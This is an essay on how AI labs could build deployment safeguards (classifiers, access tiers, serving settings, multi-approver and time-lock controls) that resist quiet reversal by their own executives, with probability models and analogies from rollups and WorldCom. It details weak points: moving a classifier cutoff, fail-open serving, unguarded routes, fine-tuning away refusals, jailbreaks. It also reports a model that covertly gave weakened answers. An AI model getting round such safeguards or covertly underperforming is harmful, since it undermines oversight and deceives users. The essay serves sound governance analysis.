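# Using software architecture to make AI lab safety commitments harder to quietly reverse

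## What do AI labs promise about deployment, and which parts of their systems carry out the promise?

Frontier AI labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Training produces the model's weights, a very large set of numbers that make up the model. To deploy the model, the lab loads the weights onto servers and lets people send requests through a website, an app or a programming interface. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the lab's safeguards, so labs guard them closely.

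Labs also publish safety frameworks, which describe the dangerous abilities a company looks for in its models and the precautions it will take if it finds them. Anthropic published its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with broadly similar ones. Anthropic (2026) describes the original policy as based on if-then commitments: if a model passed a certain capability level, such as the ability to help make biological weapons, the company should introduce stricter safeguards. Many of these safeguards are deployment restrictions, which limit who may use a model or for what, or require certain protections to be running while it is used.

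California, New York and the European Union have begun to require safety frameworks, but each company still writes its own, and the people who approve a promise usually also control the systems that carry it out. Banks and software firms have long faced a similar problem. They divide sensitive tasks among several roles, require more than one person to approve a change, lock the settings that switch features on and off, keep logs that nobody can alter undetected, and restrict access to their most valuable assets. It is much less clear how well such controls work when the head of the company wants a restriction removed.

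Suppose a lab promises that a classifier blocking help with biological weapons will run on all general traffic to one of its models. A classifier here is a separate model that checks what users send and what the main model answers, and blocks forbidden content. General traffic means every request except those from organizations that the lab has vetted and exempted. Anthropic makes a similar promise in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). It says it will keep classifiers "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers", a system it introduced in 2025, and continue exempting trusted users.

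### The commitment problem

*The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), by the economist Thomas Schelling, illustrates the underlying problem with a kidnapper who loses his nerve and wants to free his victim, but fears the victim will talk to the police. The victim promises not to, but both know that the victim will have no reason to keep quiet once free. The promise is therefore worthless, and the kidnapper may kill someone whom both of them want alive. Schelling's solution was for the victim to confess to a shameful act, or commit one on the spot, so that the kidnapper could use it as blackmail. The victim would then have a reason to stay quiet after being released. Economists call this a credible commitment, a promise others have reason to believe because breaking it would harm the person who made it or be impossible.

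In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed that even a well-informed planner who wants only the public good cannot be relied on to follow its own plan. For example, a government that doesn't want houses built on a flood plain might announce that it will never pay for dams there. If people believe the announcement, they will build elsewhere. But if houses do go up, the government will find it best to protect them, and people who foresee this will build.

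In a simplified form of the argument, public welfare *S* depends on the later policy *p* and on people's earlier actions *x*, which depend on the policy they expected. A planner who could fix the policy in advance would consider both its direct effect on welfare and its effect through people's actions, which sum to ∂*S*/∂*p* + (∂*S*/∂*x*)(d*x*/d*p*). A planner who chooses after people have acted can no longer change *x*, so they would consider only ∂*S*/∂*p* and would generally choose a different policy.

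For a lab, *x* is the trust that its promise earns. Because of that trust, officials hold off on stricter rules, hospitals and banks sign contracts, and researchers who care about safety take jobs at the lab. Just before a launch, the lab has already gained much of this trust but has yet to face the classifier's drawbacks. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), a report on the safeguards around its model Claude Opus 4, Anthropic expected the classifiers to add moderate computing costs and block some legitimate requests. A year later it released a stronger model, Claude Fable 5, with a classifier that stopped almost every biology question. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company wrote that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed general access by weeks or months.

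An executive who meant the promise when the lab made it can later want to abandon it. Pressure to abandon it then comes from people with authority inside the lab, unlike theft or hacking, where the attacker has no right to change the safeguard.

Reputation gives a lab some reason to keep its promises. A lab makes promises year after year, and if it breaks one in public, people will be less likely to believe the next. In terms of the formula, today's policy also affects future trust, and a far-sighted lab will take that effect into account. But reputation depends only on what other people can see, so a lab that can drop a restriction unobserved avoids the burden of that restriction without losing trust.

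The other part of the answer is to make the change hard to carry out. In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), the political theorist Jon Elster took his model of this from the *Odyssey*. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens' song and knows it will make him steer for the rocks. He has his crew tie him to the mast, tells them to ignore any later order to release him, and plugs their ears with wax. The wax matters as much as the rope because Ulysses is still the captain, and a crew that could hear him might obey.

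Elster later had doubts about extending the story from individuals to groups. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he pointed out that people who write constitutions often aim to bind others, such as their rivals and successors, more than themselves. A lab's current leaders may want a promise to bind both themselves before a launch and whoever runs the company in three years.

### Open and quiet reversal

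A lab quietly reverses a restriction when it removes or weakens it without the people who rely on it finding out. The reversal is open if the lab announces the change, or at least publishes it where those people can read it.

Anthropic openly reversed a safety commitment on February 24, 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) had publicly committed the company "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, explains that Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. Version 3.0 of the policy dropped that commitment. It instead lists the measures Anthropic plans to take whatever its rivals do and, separately, more ambitious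 recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone. Anthropic cited competition between developers and slow government action among its reasons. Version 3.4, in force since July 8, 2026, keeps the same arrangement.

Ten months earlier, OpenAI had written an exception into its own Preparedness Framework. The April 2025 version allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI first confirms that the risks have changed, acknowledges the adjustment publicly, and keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. This is an escape clause, whereas Anthropic's change was a repeal, but OpenAI would also be reversing itself publicly if it used the clause as written.

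Narrower promises can change faster. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it announced that it would retain all traffic to models of this class for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. Twelve weeks later it offered eligible customers an exemption. Under the plan in Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026), those customers will eventually store the data in their own cloud accounts, where automated monitoring can run on it. Until that system is ready, they may use the model with no retention, and the product page for the successor model, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, still lists this interim exemption. Anthropic announced each step and was already working on a replacement. Even so, within three months the retention promise no longer covered all traffic, and the promise about the bioweapons classifier also depends on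 the phrase "all traffic".

An open reversal can still be easy to miss. In May 2025, the month it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic amended a footnote so that its security standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic recorded the change in a public log of policy versions, but a customer or legislator who relied on the old wording would have needed a reason to check it.

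Anthropic has paused training since it dropped its pledge to pause. In version 3.1, from April 2026, it made explicit that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks fit. That November, Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks to tighten security and improve the model's alignment. Its shares rose about 7% when the market opened. No incident had forced the decision, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic would stop altogether if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. The delay and the statement may well be better evidence of good intentions than a pledge is, but both were at the company's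 discretion. Nobody outside could have required the delay, and the people who ordered it can end it.

In the policy changes just described, the lab altered a published text, and a careful reader could compare the new text with the old. A quiet reversal changes the running system but not the text. Documented examples of quiet loosening are scarce, as one would expect, but there is a well-documented example of quiet tightening, and loosening would use much the same means.

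When Anthropic launched Fable 5, the model gave deliberately weakened answers to some requests about building advanced AI, without telling the user. The company's other limits on Fable came with a visible notice. Anthropic had disclosed the hidden limit in one paragraph of the 319-page system card, the safety document that accompanies a new model. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that researchers found the paragraph within hours and objected loudly. By the next day Anthropic had apologized and said that it would make the limits visible. People learned of the practice by reading about it, before they had much time to discover it by using the model. They might eventually have noticed it through use, but this would have been difficult because Anthropic expected the limit to affect only about 0.03% of traffic.

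Goldman also mentions a wave of complaints earlier in 2026, after Anthropic quietly changed its programming tool Claude Code and developers found that it worked less well. Users do notice unannounced changes that make a product worse for them. But removing a safeguard makes the product slightly better for almost everyone who runs into the safeguard, and the people it protects are mostly not customers.

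### One model with different safeguards

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic launched one underlying model as two products with different safeguards, which made it unusually clear how much of a restriction lies outside the model itself. Claude Fable 5 was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of organizations that defend computer networks and infrastructure. Fable's classifiers flagged requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as large-scale attempts to copy the model's abilities, and sent them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic lifted some of these safeguards on Mythos. It also planned a version for biologists that would keep the cybersecurity safeguards but remove the biology and chemistry ones.

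The current pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, follows the same design. Anthropic's *Announcements* page dates both to November 9, 2026. Most of the company's own applications now send Fable's flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 and its flagged biology requests to the newer Opus 5. Fable and Mythos perform nearly the same on ordinary work. On one test of scientific research tasks, Anthropic reports scores of 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2.

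Software around the weights can thus determine whether a model answers advanced hacking questions, and the lab can configure that software differently for different customers. Both the software and the model's own behavior have several layers. Labs seldom publish who holds which permission, so the entries below describe common engineering practice, and individual labs may differ.

| Layer | Who can usually change it | How fast | Could users notice? |
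|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Teams that train the model | Hours for a small retraining, weeks for a full release | Partly, if the model starts to answer what it used to decline |
| System prompt | Product and engineering staff | Minutes | Sometimes, because users can coax a model into repeating it |
| Classifiers | The safeguards team retrains them; engineers can move the cutoff | Weeks to retrain, minutes to move the cutoff | They see fewer blocks, but cannot tell why |
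| Customer access tiers | Staff who vet customers and set account permissions | Minutes, once vetting is over | Only the customer concerned |
| Serving configuration | Infrastructure engineers, including whoever is on call | Minutes | Rarely, unless the service gets worse |
| Weight storage | A small group with access to the weights | Hours to days | No |

### The layers, from the model outward

*Trained refusals* come from rewarding the model during training for declining dangerous requests. This behavior is part of the weights, so unlike the outer layers, it stays with them when they are copied elsewhere. But further training can easily weaken it. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng, Xie and colleagues (2023) undid much of the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it further on ten harmful examples, for less than twenty cents. Any lab could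 afford this, so the weeks in the table reflect the testing that surrounds a release more than any technical obstacle.

Trained refusals make it harder to tell whether the classifier is running. Suppose the lab in the running example switches its bioweapons classifier off. A user who asks the model outright for help with a pathogen will still get a refusal, because the model itself declines. The classifier was there to stop people who can talk the model out of its refusals, a technique called jailbreaking, so only someone who jailbreaks the model will find it missing. Engineers put several defenses in a row so that the failure of one does little harm, but this also makes such a failure hard to see.

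The *system prompt* is text that the lab, or a business building on its model, places before each conversation, with instructions about tone, tools and forbidden topics. It is the quickest layer to edit, since adding or deleting an instruction takes minutes. In its safeguard plans of October 2024, Anthropic treated it as a stopgap to adjust when staff could not immediately patch a new jailbreak by other means. Users sometimes extract system prompts through clever questions and can then compare versions, but the prompt is also the weakest place to put a serious restriction, because nothing in it forces the model to comply.

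Classifiers carry out the promise in the running example. Anthropic's staff first write a "constitution" that sorts uses of the model into those that are prohibited, those that may be permissible but come close to the danger, and those that are clearly permissible. They use the constitution to generate artificial examples of each category, then train a language model on these examples to recognize harmful exchanges. The classifier monitors both the user's input and the main model's output during the conversation. In the design Anthropic outlined in 2024, it updates its score as each piece of the answer appears, so it doesn't have to wait for the full answer.

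A lab can weaken such a system by rewriting the constitution and retraining, but this is slow. After a report of a way around Fable's safeguards in June 2026, the US government imposed export controls on the new models, and Anthropic spent roughly the next two weeks reviewing the evidence and training a better classifier. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the new classifier blocked the technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless programming requests. Rewriting the biology classifier that summer took several weeks. But if a classifier produces a score and blocks anything above a cutoff, an engineer can weaken it within hours by changing that one number.

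Ordinary users would have trouble telling whether a lab had improved a classifier or weakened it. Anthropic's new biology classifier of August 2026 cut biology-related interruptions by about 85% in the company's tests. Anthropic announced the update, had consulted outside experts about the changes, and checked that the classifier still generally caught harmful requests and professional research that could be used for good or harm. If it had instead raised the cutoff without telling anyone, ordinary users would also have seen fewer interruptions. Telling the two changes apart takes a large number of dangerous test requests, which ordinary users have no reason to send, though the testers whom labs pay to find jailbreaks do. Most users have even less evidence, because more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions at launch triggered no classifier, and removing the classifier would have changed nothing in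 those sessions.

*Customer access tiers.* Some legitimate work looks like misuse. Vaccine researchers, for instance, grow the pathogens their vaccines target. Under the system Anthropic described in May 2025, it can exempt an organization with which it has an established relationship from certain classifier actions, after checking the organization's legitimacy, basic security and record of following the rules. Anthropic still monitors exempt users and reserves the right to turn the classifiers back on for them. It now runs separate verification programs for cybersecurity and the life sciences.

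These exemptions do not break the promise in the running example, which covers only general traffic. But the promise does not specify how much traffic must count as "general". Exempting ten hospitals with research laboratories would leave the restriction in place, but exempting every customer who spends more than a certain amount would remove most of the protection without making the published sentence false. Each exempt customer knows only about its own exemption.

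The serving configuration determines which copy of the model answers each request, which system prompt precedes it, which classifiers run, and what happens if a classifier doesn't respond in time. If the system lets requests through when a classifier is slow, it will drop the restriction just when the servers are busiest, without anyone deciding to do so that day. The configuration also has to cover every route to the model, including the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. In 2025 Anthropic listed its classifiers as consistent across such platforms, while the technical implementation of its slower monitoring, which examines conversations afterward, differed somewhat.

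The export controls of June 2026 show how much this layer can do at once. They required Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals immediately. Anthropic wrote that it suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every user because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. It restored access to Fable on July 1. That change was impossible to miss, but someone with the same kind of access could skip the classifier on one route to the model, or for one region, with no visible effect.

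*Weight storage.* The weights are the lowest layer of the system. Anyone who copies them to a server without the surrounding software removes every safeguard except the trained refusals, and a little further training removes those. Labs work hard to prevent theft, for example by requiring two people to authorize access. But they also run their models for their own research, and Anthropic says in its current policy that internal tools may have fewer restrictions than the products it sells. Customers can't observe what happens on these internal servers. The promise in the running example would not cover internal use unless the lab counted its own employees as general traffic.

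### Ending a restriction without breaking it

The lab can also decide that the restriction no longer applies, without changing any layer. Anthropic activated its classifiers for Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, because it could not rule out that the model was dangerous enough to require them. In the same report, the company therefore reserves the right to turn the measures off if it determines that a model falls below the capability threshold.

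This seems reasonable, since a safeguard that blocks legitimate biology for no benefit should go. But the lab makes the determination, and the evidence is open to interpretation. By February 2026 Anthropic had found its preset capability levels "far more ambiguous" than expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the tests could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that it was high either. Anthropic says it has erred on the side of caution in such cases, and its handling of Opus 4 supports that. A lab under pressure to launch could read similar results the other way and switch off its classifier in good faith. The reversal would be open if the lab published the new determination, but if it kept the determination internal, outsiders would go on believing that the safeguard was still running.

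Different teams manage these layers: one trains the model, another tunes classifiers, and a third approves customers. They all ultimately report to the same few executives. Anthropic has acknowledged this in writing. For models that could automate AI research, it recommends controls or monitoring to keep employees, "up to and including the company's CEO", from getting around the rules on internal use. This is one of a set of recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone.

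## What separates a control that resists pressure from one that only adds friction?

A lab that wants to bind its own chief executive needs different controls from one worried about a rogue employee. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, faced both problems within a year with its chatbot, Grok.

In May 2025, Grok began bringing up theories about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the system prompt and reversed it. The company said someone had circumvented its usual review of prompt changes, and it promised extra checks on what employees could edit, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). IT-Online reported that xAI also began publishing Grok's prompts so that the public could comment on every change. Visible prompts had already helped that February, when users spotted an employee's edit that shielded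 Elon Musk and Donald Trump from claims that they spread misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI reverted that edit too.

Grok's limits on sexual images loosened in a different way. Former employees told Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin (*Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*) that the company rolled back guardrails and ignored internal warnings while Musk pressed for more use of the product. For most of 2025 its AI safety team had two or three people. Gold (*Elon Musk’s xAI under fire for failing to rein in ‘digital undressing’*) cites a source who said that Musk "was really unhappy" at a meeting about restrictions on the image generator. Around that time, three safety staff announced they were leaving. Weeks later, users were getting Grok to undress real women in photographs. Both accounts rely heavily on anonymous sources, and xAI gave neither a substantive reply. But if they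 are right, stricter review of changes would not have helped, because the reviewers worked for Musk and nobody was evading them.

An executive facing a launch date can order a change that a control is meant to prevent, and the people who run the control will usually treat the order as legitimate. Security planning usually assumes a different threat, a rogue employee acting against the wishes of the people in charge, who can appoint the guards, read the logs and punish the offender. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), a proposal for what labs should tell regulators, describes insiders as employees or contractors with privileged access, and lists personal grievances, ideology and espionage as possible motives.

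Auditors call it management override when managers bypass financial controls. An older standard of the PCAOB, the US regulator of company auditors, warns that managers can commit fraud by overriding controls "that otherwise appear to be operating effectively". A control may therefore pass every routine test and still fail to stop the person in charge. Morrow writes in *Achilles' heel* that the people who design and implement the controls can also bypass them. An engineer at a lab may be in a weaker position to resist pressure than an accountant, because falsifying accounts is a crime, while switching off a voluntary safeguard may be legal.

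### Four effects

A control can prevent a change, require someone's consent to it, delay it, or disclose it. The social scientist Ignacio Sánchez-Cuenca observes that commitments typically work by restricting a person's discretion or by attaching penalties to some choices. Prevention and consent restrict discretion, while disclosure attaches a penalty. Delay also penalizes a change when a launch date is close, but an executive who knows about the wait can make the request earlier.

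For the promise to run a bioweapons classifier on all general traffic, the four effects might look like this:

| Effect | What the control does | How an executive might get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention | Nobody at the lab can switch the classifier off | Serve the model through a new route that has no classifier |
| Consent | The classifier stays on unless three of five named people agree | Pressure the five, or replace some of them |
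| Delay | Any change waits 14 days | Ask early, or declare an emergency |
| Disclosure | Someone outside the lab receives a notice of any change | Weaken the classifier through a setting that triggers no notice |

Controls that prevent a reversal are the rarest kind. In *Ulysses Unbound*, Elster quotes Spinoza on laws "so firmly established that even the king himself cannot repeal them". Spinoza's example is Persia in the Book of Daniel, where the king spends a day trying to rescue Daniel from a decree he signed himself. A lab owns its servers and employs the people who configure them, so it is hard to create a deployment restriction that the lab cannot remove.

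A control only adds friction when it makes a change slower or harder but gives nobody the power to refuse or expose it. Some controls appear to require consent but still only add friction, because the approver's job is just to check that the form is complete or because approvers who refuse are soon replaced.

### The five questions

Five questions help to tell whether a control would resist internal pressure:

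1. Who can change the control itself?
2. Can the person applying pressure replace those who may refuse?
3. Is there an emergency override, and who sees its use?
4. Who learns of the change, and are any of them outside the lab?
5. How long must the change wait?

Cryptocurrency networks are good test cases for these questions because they publish their approval rules and enforce many of them in software. A rollup is a network that processes transactions for a larger blockchain, usually Ethereum. Many rollups have a security council whose members hold separate cryptographic keys, and the software accepts certain changes only when enough members sign.

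**Who can change the control itself?** Upgrades to the rollup Scroll needed signatures from nine of the twelve members of its council. In April 2026, Scroll's *Governance Update* proposed dissolving the council because of its cost and transferring its powers to a new "Scroll Admin" group, ideally within ten days. The post said this would need the council's support. By July the council no longer existed. L2BEAT, a research group that monitors rollups and had held a seat on the council, describes the removal in *Security Councils in Practice* (2026) as a decision that came directly from Scroll's team. L2BEAT thought a vote of token holders and a wait of at least 30 days would have been more suitable.

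The nine-signature rule made a bad upgrade much harder, but it did not save the council. Scroll's team had its own keys for operational settings. Over six days it used them to raise two multipliers in the transaction fee formula, and users overpaid. The council had a formal duty to protect users from abuse but no way to monitor those settings. A lab could likewise require five signatures to switch off its classifier while letting a single engineer change the classifier's cutoff.

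**A control resists pressure better when the person applying the pressure can't replace those who may refuse.** The rules in Scroll's *Security Council* let the Scroll Foundation appoint members and remove them mid-term if it judged this necessary to protect its own interests and those of the token holders. At Arbitrum, another rollup, token holders elect the council, half at a time. At Base, which the exchange Coinbase launched, nine of twelve approvers must agree to an upgrade, and eleven of the twelve are outside Coinbase. One of those eleven is a former core contributor to Base, so they are not all equally independent.

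L2BEAT's *The Stages Framework*, a public grading scheme for rollups, requires a council of at least eight people with a 75% approval threshold. It counts signers from the same organization as one, and it requires the council to publish its members' names or pseudonyms. Under that rule, five approvers on a lab's payroll would count as one. This is harsh, since employees do sometimes refuse orders, but it is closer to the truth than counting them as five. An executive can also get around a refusal without firing anyone, by moving the approval to a different team in a reorganization.

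**Is there an emergency override, and who sees its use?** Arbitrum's council can make an emergency upgrade with no delay, while an ordinary upgrade takes about 17 days. Scroll's council could skip the vote in an emergency and report to the community afterward. L2BEAT warns that an attacker could manufacture urgency to push a council into approving something malicious. At a lab, a launch date already creates time pressure, so no one would have to manufacture urgency.

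It helps to separate emergency powers that tighten a restriction from those that loosen it. At the rollup Optimism, the foundation can pause the whole network without waiting for ten signatures. The pause expires after six months, the council can lift it sooner, and the foundation cannot repeat it without the council's approval. A lab could let any on-call engineer take a model offline but require several people to approve running it without its classifier. Some emergencies call for loosening, such as when a faulty classifier blocks every request. An override for these could expire after a few hours and alert someone who doesn't report to the person using it.

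**Who learns of the change, and are any of them outside the lab?** Publishing a change may not be enough for people to learn of it. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced 710 commitments through successive versions of AI developers' safety frameworks and compared each change with the developer's own account of the revision. For 64% of the material changes, the account did not make clear which commitment had changed and in what direction. For 30%, it did not even mention the general type of commitment. Developers left 70% of weakened commitments unidentified, compared with 52% of strengthened ones. A language model did the first round of coding and no second person coded the changes independently, so the exact figures are less certain than the general pattern.

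A quiet change to the running system leaves no revised text to check, so someone outside the lab needs to receive information about the change, understand it and be able to act on it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that nobody is currently in that position, and concludes that if a lab's internal safety governance fails, "no external mechanism picks up the slack".

**How long must the change wait?** A time lock is software that blocks a change until a fixed delay has passed. L2BEAT's grading scheme requires a delay of at least seven days for upgrades that start outside the council, and 30 days for its highest grade. The delay is meant to let users withdraw their money before an upgrade they dislike takes effect. A lab's customers could also leave before a change, but the people a bioweapons classifier protects have nothing to withdraw, so a delay helps them only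 if someone else uses it to object.

### The chance that enough approvers yield

Suppose a lab requires three of five approvers to agree before anyone switches off the classifier, and that under pressure each yields with probability 0.3, independently of the others. The chance that exactly three yield is 10 × 0.3³ × 0.7² = 0.1323, where 10 is the number of ways to choose three people out of five. The chance is 0.0284 for exactly four and 0.0024 for all five. The total is 0.163, about half the 0.3 risk with a single approver.

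Now suppose all five approvers face the same pressure. They have the same boss, hear the same argument about a competitor's launch, and either all yield or all refuse. The chance of approval is then 0.3, and four of the five approvers add no protection.

Replacing approvers does more damage. If the executive can swap one approver for someone certain to agree, and the other four still decide independently, the chance of approval rises from 0.163 to 0.348. With two such replacements it is 0.657. With three it is 0.927 if each new approver agrees with probability 0.95, and it approaches 1 as that probability rises toward 1.

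Requiring more approvals from a larger group adds much less protection if the same pressure can sway all the approvers. If nine of twelve must approve and each independently has the same 0.3 chance of giving in, the chance that enough of them do falls to 0.0017. If there is a one-in-five chance that shared pressure makes all twelve give in or hold out together, that figure rises to about 0.061, roughly 36 times as high. A lab would therefore gain more from adding one approver whom its executives can't influence than from adding several more employees.

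The 0.3 figure is illustrative, and real approvers may be far more or less compliant. If each is more likely than not to yield, a majority rule is weaker than a single approver. With a 0.6 chance of each agreeing, the probability that at least three of five agree is 0.683. The calculation also assumes that the executive asks only once. If the executive made four independent attempts, each with a 0.163 chance of success, at least one would succeed about 51% of the time. A rule against resubmitting a rejected request for some months would limit such repeated attempts.

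### The chance that someone speaks out

A similar calculation applies to disclosure. Let *m* be the number of people who know about a quiet reversal, *q* the chance that any one of them speaks out on a given day, and *T* the number of days. Each person stays silent for a day with probability 1 − *q*, so the chance that at least one speaks out within *T* days is

1 − (1 − *q*)^(*mT*).

With ten informed people and a daily chance of 0.001 each, disclosure is about 1% likely after one day and 26% after 30.

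With a 30-day time lock, anyone who spoke out during those 30 days would do so while the classifier was still running, which would change what they could achieve. The lock would not change the 26% chance that someone speaks out in that time, since the same people could do so just as easily after an immediate change. Its usefulness also depends on how many people know about the change. If only three do, the chance that someone speaks out within 30 days falls to 9%, and if only the executive and one loyal engineer know, the wait may accomplish nothing.

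The daily chance of 0.001 is also illustrative, and probably too high. It implies that each person has about a 31% chance of speaking out within a year. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) used a closely related formula to estimate leak rates from three exposed scandals, including the US National Security Agency's mass surveillance and the Tuskegee syphilis study. The estimates ranged from about 0.0004% to 0.0245% per person per year. At the highest rate, ten people would have about a 0.02% chance of exposing the reversal within 30 days.

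Grimes deliberately kept his estimates of the leak rate low by counting whole workforces, though most of those people probably knew nothing. For a scandal over faulty forensic science at the FBI, he counted 500 people, although only 28 agents did the hair analysis at its center. Putting 28 into his formula gives a rate of about 0.4% per person per year, so the chance of a leak among ten people over 30 days is still less than half a percent. He also acknowledges that his estimates may be biased upward because all his cases are secrets that came out.

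The formula treats people as independent and their willingness to talk as constant. In a later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, Grimes calls the process memoryless, meaning that someone who has kept quiet for 29 days is as likely to speak on the thirtieth as on the first. People at a lab might instead speak up at once or get used to the situation. They also watch what happens to one another. The philosopher Charles Pigden calls a conspiracy "defectible" if its members would lose little and gain much by leaving it. *Suspicious conspiracy theories* applies this idea to Edward Snowden, who revealed the surveillance program despite how much he stood to lose. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that a former xAI engineer sued the company in June 2026, alleging that it had illegally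 fired him for raising safety concerns. Hearing of such a case may lower colleagues' own *q*, whether or not the allegation is true.

A lab that wants outsiders to learn of a reversal should set up an automatic notice that goes to an outside reader before the change and that the executive cannot cancel. This would be far more reliable than counting on uneasy employees to leak the news.

### The case for friction

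A second reviewer or a short wait catches some mistakes, even if neither could stop a chief executive. Most people who change a lab's systems are not trying to break a promise, but they do make errors, such as mistyping a number, editing the wrong region's settings, or forgetting to turn the classifier back on after fixing an outage. L2BEAT reports that members of Scroll's council often found typos and bugs in upgrade instructions, and once found a wrongly assigned permission that Scroll had to correct. If a lab never faces serious internal pressure, catching such mistakes may be most of what its controls do.

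Friction also helps against impulsive decisions. An executive who has just read about a rival's launch may demand at midnight that the classifier be removed, then reconsider by morning. With a required one-day wait, the removal goes ahead only if the executive still wants it the next day.

The best argument for friction is that it forces people to put a request to remove a safeguard in writing. Some people who would tell an engineer in a corridor that the classifier is a nuisance will not file a request to remove the bioweapons safeguard before Thursday's launch, with their name and reason attached, knowing that a journalist or a court might one day read it. The form also gives a junior engineer a way to resist without openly refusing, because asking a superior to follow the normal procedure is much safer than saying no.

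Scroll's team had to make its request in public. In the discussion that followed, token holders' representatives asked who would hold the new keys, how many signatures a change would need, and why there was no formal vote. One said the decisions seemed to have been made already. The representatives had a written explanation and a chance to object, but the council was gone three months later.

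## Does separation of duties hold when the order comes from the top?

Separation of duties divides a sensitive task so that no single role can complete it. If one clerk approves invoices and another pays them, a clerk who wants to pay a fake invoice has to persuade or deceive the other.

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder applied the idea to computers in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), calling it "separation of privilege". They argued that a lock that needs two keys is safer than a lock that needs one because different people or organizations can hold the keys, so "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to open it. Their examples were bank safe-deposit boxes and nuclear weapons that fire only if two people give the correct command.

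David Clark and David Wilson worked out a version of separation of duties for businesses in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987). Military security was mostly about keeping secrets, while companies worried more about employees falsifying records. In Clark and Wilson's model, people can change important data only by running approved programs, and the system keeps a list of who may run which program on which data. Someone has to check that the list separates duties properly, and anyone who can approve a program or change its entry in the list may not run it. Clark and Wilson accepted that employees could still collude. They suggested, as one remedy, choosing at random who handles each task, so that would-be conspirators can't count on working together.

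The US standards institute NIST made separation of duties a standard requirement in *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020). Under control AC-5, an organization must identify which duties it needs to separate, document them, and set access permissions to match. The guidance adds that people who administer access should not also administer audits. The stated aim is to reduce the risk of malicious activity "without collusion", so the control offers little assurance against several people acting together, and even less against a boss who can instruct them all.

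### Splitting the work on a classifier

Most companies enforce the separation through roles. An administrator attaches permissions to each role and assigns people to roles. When someone tries to change a setting, the system blocks the change unless one of their roles permits it. A static rule forbids anyone from holding two conflicting roles. A dynamic rule lets a person hold both but not use both on the same item, so an engineer may write some changes and release others, but never release their own.

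For the promise to run a bioweapons classifier on all general traffic, a lab could divide the work as follows:

| Duty | Who does it | What the software allows | What it blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the classifier | Safeguards researchers | Submitting a new version | Releasing it or changing the cutoff |
| Set the cutoff | A team that studies misuse | Changing the score above which the system blocks an exchange | Editing the classifier or the servers' configuration |
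| Release it | Deployment engineers | Putting an approved version and cutoff on the live servers | Editing either one |
| Audit it | Internal auditors | Reading the live configuration and the history of changes | Changing anything |

A deployment engineer can't raise the cutoff until the classifier blocks nothing, and the misuse team, which can choose such a cutoff, can't put it on the live servers. Removing the protection this way takes at least two people, and if the auditors are paying attention, an auditor would also have to keep quiet.

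Suppose the chief executive wants to disable the classifier before a launch, and the head of the misuse team refuses to raise the cutoff. The executive can appoint a new head, or tell the administrator to give that permission to someone more willing. The new person raises the cutoff, an engineer releases the change, and the software accepts both steps because each person holds the right role. If the administrator can assign roles to themselves, one person can do both steps. Clark and Wilson's rule would require two people, because the administrator could not use the permission, but both would still work for the same executive.

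The software enforces whatever list of roles it has, so separation of duties is only as strong as the restrictions on changing the list and on hiring and firing the people on it.

### WorldCom

Finance has dealt with this problem for decades, and its best-known case is WorldCom, an American telephone company that collapsed in 2002. The board's own *Report of Investigation by the Special Investigative Committee* (2003) found more than $9 billion in false or unsupported accounting entries made from 1999 to 2002. Much of the fraud concerned line costs, the fees WorldCom paid other companies to carry its calls. In 2001 and early 2002, staff moved billions of dollars of these costs into asset accounts, which made the company look more profitable because it could spread the cost of an asset over many years.

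Scott Sullivan, WorldCom's chief financial officer, directed the scheme, but employees in accounting departments in several locations entered the figures. WorldCom had divided the work among them, so a clerk acting alone would have had trouble hiding a fraud of that size, but the employees' instructions came down from Sullivan.

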